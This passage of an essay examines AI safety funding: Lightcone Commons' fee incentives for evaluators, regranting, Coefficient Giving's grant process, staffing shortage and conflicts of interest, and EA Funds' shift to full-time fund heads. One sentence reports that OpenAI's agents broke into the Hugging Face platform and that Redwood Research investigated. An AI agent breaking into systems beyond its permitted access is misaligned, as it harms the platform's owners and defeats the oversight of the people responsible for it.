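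The first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. People who applied later would hear back around 23 January. A reader calculated that applicants on such a schedule would wait two to five months. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a closed list and that later waits would average about two months. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027. He also wanted most of the successful applicants to get at least part of their money within two weeks through speculation grants, though these were limited in the first round.

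Applicants at least have a date to plan around, which Hepburn had wanted from the LTFF. Payment is less certain, because Habryka told applicants to expect money within a month of the decision but gave funders two months to send it. He would ban any funder who missed the two-month deadline from future rounds.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, that funders had decided the first round's grants. Habryka had expected them to distribute $15 million to $25 million. It will take longer to find out whether the evaluators chose well, since few projects could show results within weeks of funding.

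### What a 2% fee rewards

Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluator who directed the money and 3% to the platform. Large funders pay lower rates. At the full rates, a $20 million round would bring the platform $600,000, more than Habryka had said he needed for a year of Lightspeed. This probably makes Lightcone Commons easier to sustain than its predecessor, as long as it keeps attracting funders.

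An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. At the minimum of 60 to 80 hours for a first round, that is $500 to $670 an hour. EA Funds offered its part-time managers about $60 an hour in 2023, and someone speaking for the fund doubted that pay was what limited their hours. Higher pay might still persuade a busy researcher to set aside two weeks, especially when the commitment has an end date.

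It is less clear that the fee buys careful work. The evaluator earns the same $40,000 whether she spends 60 hours or 200, unless the extra reading persuades funders to give her more money next time. Funders can look for signs of care by reading evaluations and watching recorded debates before committing anything, but Habryka suggested that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on this. That is enough time to learn whether an evaluator writes clearly and shares the funder's outlook, but it is much harder to learn whether her grants will succeed. An evaluator who understands this has a reason to recommend what funders already like.

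Evaluators have only a few donors to please. Tallinn's tentative pledge of $10 million was about two-fifths of the money listed for the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was expected to add about $5 million. Tallinn has a record of choosing evaluators with quite different views and giving them wide latitude, which reduces the pressure to agree with him, but newer donors may not do the same.

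The fee also gives evaluators a reason to prefer large grants. An evaluator would earn the same amount for filling a $2 million budget with two grants of $1 million or forty grants of $50,000, but the forty small grants would take far more reading. She would also earn less if she advised funders to keep their money because the remaining projects were weak. Lightspeed's flat $20,000 avoided both problems, although it paid careful and careless evaluators the same amount.

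Mowshowitz described feeling pulled to do more, since he could always spend more time studying organisations or trying to steer more funding, and the sums could rival his lifetime earnings. He worried that the role might make the information and conversations around him less honest. That hadn't happened at SFF, and he reminds himself that funders trust him because he spends his time understanding things rather than maximising the money he directs. His restraint is reassuring, but a system for paying evaluators shouldn't depend on it.

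### Why researchers leave funds and still make grants

Regrantors have even fewer duties than evaluators. They don't have to respond to applicants, which may help explain why Adam Gleave, Bergal's example, became a regrantor after leaving the LTFF.

Regrantors seem to stay active without that obligation. *Where regrantors give*, a public record from Manifund, a charity that runs a regranting programme, lists 22 regrantors who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, or about 15 grants each at an average of about $15,000 per grant. In the 2025 cycle they spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget.

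Some researchers also run small funds alone. Max Harms manages a fund for work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms (2026) reported in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that he had awarded $27,000 in prizes in July and was adding $48,000 in September. He also planned to make small grants through Lightcone Commons. He said the awards reflected only his own perspective and asked readers to email him about work he might have missed.

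Answering every applicant mostly takes organisation, so a fund could have staff do it while researchers judge the proposals they understand. Lightcone Commons comes close to this arrangement. Regranting alone would disadvantage newcomers, because regrantors are most likely to fund people they have already met or whose work they have read. A newcomer with no contacts needs someone whose job includes reading unsolicited applications.

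### Evaluators with their own projects to fund

Lightspeed chose its evaluators partly for their networks, including their ties to applicants and referees, so a strict recusal rule would have removed some of the knowledge it was paying for. Some of Lightcone Commons' evaluators run organisations that depend on donations. Habryka runs the platform, selects most of its evaluators, serves as one himself, and leads a charity that has struggled to raise money.

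In December 2026, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) combined an update on Lightcone Commons with a fundraising letter for Balsa Research, a policy group that Mowshowitz helps with advice and fundraising. Balsa hoped to raise $650,000. The appeal was public and not improper, but some of its readers may also be donors who decide how much money he directs.

The main safeguard is openness to funders. By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform can see each evaluator's ranking, so they would notice if somebody put a friend's project first. They may not learn why, since evaluators don't have to explain their rankings and can restrict who sees their written assessments. Even so, a large donor on the platform can check far more than a small donor to the LTFF could. Outsiders see only what participants choose to publish, which may be very little. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply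 for funding*, evaluators can make their rankings public, including how much of each recommendation funders paid for.

Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. This protects applicants from a hostile evaluator, such as the head of a rival organisation, and helps unusual projects that only one person appreciates. But it also makes mistakes more likely to get through. Suppose eight evaluators consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it excellent. The chance that at least one recommends it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Funders can still decline to follow that evaluator, and Lightcone can refuse to send the money through its own charity or company, but another funder could pay the project directly.

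Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried in November that the field was returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022, when FTX's Future Fund was active. He asked how Lightcone Commons could make it go better this time. In the comments, he said he wanted somebody to set up a way to report concerns about people in the field, but didn't know how to avoid a chilling effect. Austin Chen suggested an "AI safety court" to rule on such allegations.

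## Full-time staff: Coefficient Giving and the new EA Funds

Part-time managers and paid evaluators decide where a fairly small share of AI safety money goes. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a directory compiled largely from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. The other funders listed gave about $154 million combined, including $35 million from SFF and $3 million from the LTFF. On those rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures.

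### From first conversation to payment

A grant usually begins when an employee, the grant investigator, notices a person or organisation and arranges a call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short note for a senior colleague, so that applicants only have to provide detailed plans if the grant has a good chance. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. Senior staff then read a longer write-up and decide, often within one or two weeks.

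Coefficient Giving recommends most of its grants to a partner such as Good Ventures, which does the legal checks and sends the money. More than 99.5% of the grants it approves internally eventually receive funding. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad.

Coefficient Giving has since removed some of these steps. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking said in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Her team had recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, 12 days after the first conversation. That is very fast, but she picked the example, and a median for all applicants would be more informative.

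### The 2025 request for technical proposals

Until 2025, Coefficient Giving had very few people who could judge technical research. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team for it, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for a year or two, partly because it was hard to hire suitable people. He also said that when colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

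The new team's first big effort was Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and the team aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough.

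If the team met both targets and payment took the median time from 2024, an individual would wait a little over three months to be paid, plus the time spent writing the proposal, and a foreign university would wait about five months. Both waits are much shorter than the NIH's, but the LTFF's median decision took only 29 days. The team warned that anyone applying after the April deadline would wait longer, because most of its staff had moved on to other stages.

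Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the request helped to raise technical grantmaking from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. These totals include technical grants made outside the request. The team used a different approval process for the request to move faster, and other teams were considering something similar.

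Jake Mendel wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (late 2025) that the team had only three grant investigators. Each would therefore have handled about 67 successful grants, together worth $52 million. With 230 working days in a year, that leaves less than three and a half days per grant, and the same days had to cover rejected applications, strategy and hiring. This is still far more than the hour or two that an LTFF application got, but an investigation that lasts two months may take only a few days of anyone's time.

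MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises training places on the team, lists four of these investigators as mentors. Two came from research, and the other two from consulting and operations. Jake Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Max Nadeau had worked on interpretability and the robustness of machine learning. Mendel joined in November 2024, and Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel* now lists him on a different team, for special projects in case transformative AI arrives soon.

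With so few investigators, one person's background can decide whether a research area gets funded. A colleague commented under Mendel's post that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, which the colleague knew much less well. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. It set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for conceptual work on the risks.

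Another commenter, who had spoken to the team three times, thought most of its grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The commenter had sent the team a list of about ten people who might provide it, many of whom didn't want to give up research but would have liked a regranting budget. This fits Parikh's argument that full-time grantmakers tend to miss ideas that others look down on, although both critics hold views about alignment that many good researchers would dispute.

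### Commissioning new organisations

Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, which an LTFF manager with five hours a week could rarely do. Jason Gross, for example, asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to plan something bigger and gave them $1 million. They went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which suggests that investors liked it but is little evidence about safety.

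In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) describes "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker decides what the field lacks, writes a plan for an organisation to supply it, and looks for a founder. Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team and estimates that a third of his time went on work that wasn't directly about grants, such as advising recipients and writing strategy memos. Volunteers at a fund seem unlikely to have time for that.

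Full-time staff can also handle much larger sums. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Over its whole history, the LTFF has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds.

Irving's group wants to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental research on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains the terms. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. The base includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers, so working scientists will award some of the money.

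The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, compared with the four to six months that complex grants used to take. A well-known founder may need less checking than a stranger, but six weeks is still short for judging a plan of this size. The conditions on the last $52 million save money if Resolution can't hire enough people, but they don't depend on whether its research works.

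Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, extends this approach to founders whom its staff haven't met. *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, along with talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three stages of funding: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch it, and up to $200 million or more to expand. The first stage doesn't require a legal entity, and founders can ask for more money after three months if things go well.

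Strong candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting, followed by a quick decision. The team doesn't expect to answer all the other submissions, and it automatically filters out those that are off-topic or that its systems identify as AI-written. It may stop accepting submissions if too many arrive. By contrast, the LTFF committed to answering every applicant, though it was often late.

### Too few grantmakers for the money

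Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025. Its head of AI grantmaking said that staff time was still the main limit. The organisation had made the same point in May in a hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). It said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the role went unfilled, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

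Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He found it especially hard to turn people down for that reason. The governance team closed its open call in January 2026 to give staff more time to look for gaps themselves. Hiring more full-time staff had not stopped the queue from growing, because the budget and the team's ambitions grew too.

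This pressure favours large grants. A grantmaker who completes one grant a week for 50 weeks has to average $600,000 per grant to reach $30 million. At $50,000 each, those grants would total $2.5 million. In its governance call, *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving asked projects needing less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first. It also preferred researchers with a record of good work and the backing of a think tank or university lab. It did have a separate programme for individuals changing careers, and its technical call offered grants as small as $50,000. But someone with an unusual idea and no institution was better off applying to the LTFF.

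One commenter on the hiring post, who has sometimes served as an SFF evaluator, didn't see why money should go unspent. The commenter named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators look into such groups for a month or two and fund them. The commenter argued that either this is easy and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it is hard and SFF should stop.

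A team leader at Coefficient Giving gave several reasons why good organisations still have funding gaps. Some want money from other donors, and some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the bar. Others had recently received a grant, or were waiting for a renewal that nobody had time to investigate. The first two reasons are sound, but the last two result from a shortage of staff time, which part-time evaluators could help with. The team leader also had private information that made him doubt some of SFF's choices. Another commenter sensibly suggested telling SFF which explanation applied to which organisation.

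### When one funder is wrong

When one funder has most of the money, its mistakes are hard for others to correct. If its few technical grantmakers undervalue a line of research, the people doing that research may have to find other work. Requiring only one other person's approval makes decisions faster but removes some chances to catch an error, especially when both people have read the same memos and trust the same advisers.

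Berger answers that the organisation funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also warned his staff against treating grantees as subcontractors for their own strategy. Funding from other sources is growing too. Under the funder bulletin's estimates for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 56%, mostly because of the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. But funding may be less diverse than it appears, since Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety donors.

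Funders may also share a financial interest in the companies. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critic argued that donors with the same friends, advisers and financial stake in Anthropic would end up funding similar things, but acknowledged that governments and older foundations could dilute this effect. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor called the organisation a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected much of the new wealth to flow through it.

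Stan pointed out that outside scrutiny of AI companies could come to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which relies on funding from Coefficient Giving, was one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into the software platform Hugging Face. But most of that funding has so far come from Good Ventures, and there is no evidence that it softened the investigation.

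### Conflicts that a salary doesn't remove

An employee without a research project of her own can't fund it or use her position to hold back a rival. Full-time staff therefore have fewer conflicts of this kind than evaluators who run their own charities, but they have many of the same other ties. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It treats these ties as both conflicts and useful sources of information, much as the LTFF did. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had sections on grant investigations, gifts and personal investments.

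Coefficient Giving's leadership has ties to MATS too. Berger disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. In the same letter, he praised MATS as one of Coefficient Giving's best early bets. MATS also places trainees on the technical team, where they help to investigate grants, so a grantee is training some of its funder's future staff. These ties would make it difficult for anybody at Coefficient Giving to judge MATS as an outsider would, though they are not hidden or necessarily harmful.

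Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, disclosed that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and also had equity in OpenAI, but he declined to give the amount. He said he didn't want to dismiss the conflict of interest or deny that it affected his views, but he objected to people inferring his opinions on particular questions from his marriage. At one point he thought the conflict might rule out his working on safety standards for AI companies.

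Staff may also be assessing organisations where they would one day like to work. Berger wrote that some recruits could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and that several senior people had left in 2025. He was glad that research groups such as METR could host this kind of work, sometimes with Coefficient Giving's support.

### Would professional grantmakers do better?

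In June 2025 the head of an AI policy group that had just run out of money proposed that AI safety funders hire full-time staff who had made grants for ordinary foundations. He had looked up the grantmakers at five of these funders and found almost nobody with that experience. The new staff would check budgets, management and performance targets, and safety researchers would advise part-time on the technical details. He also wanted funders to give applications a score on each written criterion. Several of the five funders had rejected his group, so he had a grievance, but he had also spent five years running scored grant competitions for homelessness services.

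Someone on the LTFF's side replied that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time. Many would advise or work ten hours a week, but a fund must spend as long testing a part-timer's judgement as a full-timer's, and gets about a quarter of the hours in return. Part-timers also tend to leave sooner. High salaries might help, but people in the charity world are quick to suspect self-dealing.

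Testing candidates can take a lot of time. Suppose a fund spends 40 hours on each of ten candidates and hires one. Over a 50-week year, those 400 hours equal a fifth of the hours worked by a hire who works 40 hours a week, and four-fifths of those worked by one who works ten. So this half of the reply is an argument for full-time staff, provided that a fund can find them.

Mendel's experience suggests that they are hard to find. He was the only candidate left when he got his offer, and he thinks most people who could succeed in research don't want to leave it. However, the Coefficient Giving team leader who answered the SFF evaluator said generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, and named four such hires who did well. Both accounts can be true if only the technical posts need a researcher. In that case the policy director's division of labour, which is close to how the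 NIH works, looks reasonable.

Coefficient Giving already gets a little help from part-time experts. Technical advisers helped write the 2025 request, and the governance team could send applications to outside experts. It promised a first reply within three weeks but warned that consulting busy advisers might take longer, so part-time experts can cause delays even when they don't make the decision.

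### EA Funds hires full-time leaders

EA Funds, which had far less money, came to the same conclusion. Loïc Watine, who became its director in January 2026, wrote in an update that spring that each fund needed a full-time leader. EA Funds still valued part-time managers for their expertise and contacts, but he thought that strategy, fundraising and the search for good applicants all suffered when nobody worked on them full-time.

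His main evidence was the Animal Welfare Fund. In just over a year under full-time leadership, its annual fundraising grew from about $3 million to about $10 million. Better management probably contributed, but the growth is stronger evidence of better fundraising than of better grant choices.

Watine was also recruiting a head for the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports community building, research on which causes matter most, and similar projects. The job didn't require grantmaking experience. The new head would also run a separate grants programme for local and national groups. CEA, which houses the EAIF, runs its own events and community programmes, so some applicants may be asking CEA to fund alternatives to its own work. Watine noted that part of the EAIF's value lies in funding things CEA wouldn't prioritise, but whether it can do so will depend on how much independence its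 head gets.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF in August 2026, is the most direct test of the new approach. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. At the launch, EA Funds was hiring a second full-time grantmaker, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants, and someone to run operations for all its funds. Neither Lundin nor Watine has a background in technical safety research, so the fund will need that knowledge from its new hire or from outside. The fund named only one adviser, Parikh.

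The fund mostly makes grants below $150,000 and doesn't expect to go above about $1 million, whereas Project Tailwind's grants start at $200,000. It takes rolling applications from anyone, in the hope of finding projects that nobody would have thought to commission. The fund's first $1 million or so would pay for only about 20 grants of $50,000, and it was looking for more donors.

Two people may not have much more time for each application than the LTFF's managers did. If Lundin spends half his time on applications and his colleague spends 80%, they will have 2,600 hours a year between them. If the fund receives about 900 applications a year, as the LTFF did in 2023 and early 2024, each will get just under three hours. One participating manager's estimate of the LTFF's staffing works out to 3.4 hours per application. Any improvement would have to come from regular hours, better organisation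 and someone whose main job is to track the queue.

Lundin's team promised quick and reliable answers but declined to give a response time in days until it was confident it could meet one. It warned that responses would be slower in the first few months while staff settled in. It planned to publish its first quarterly report, with an update on its metrics, by the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge it by those reports rather than the launch announcement.
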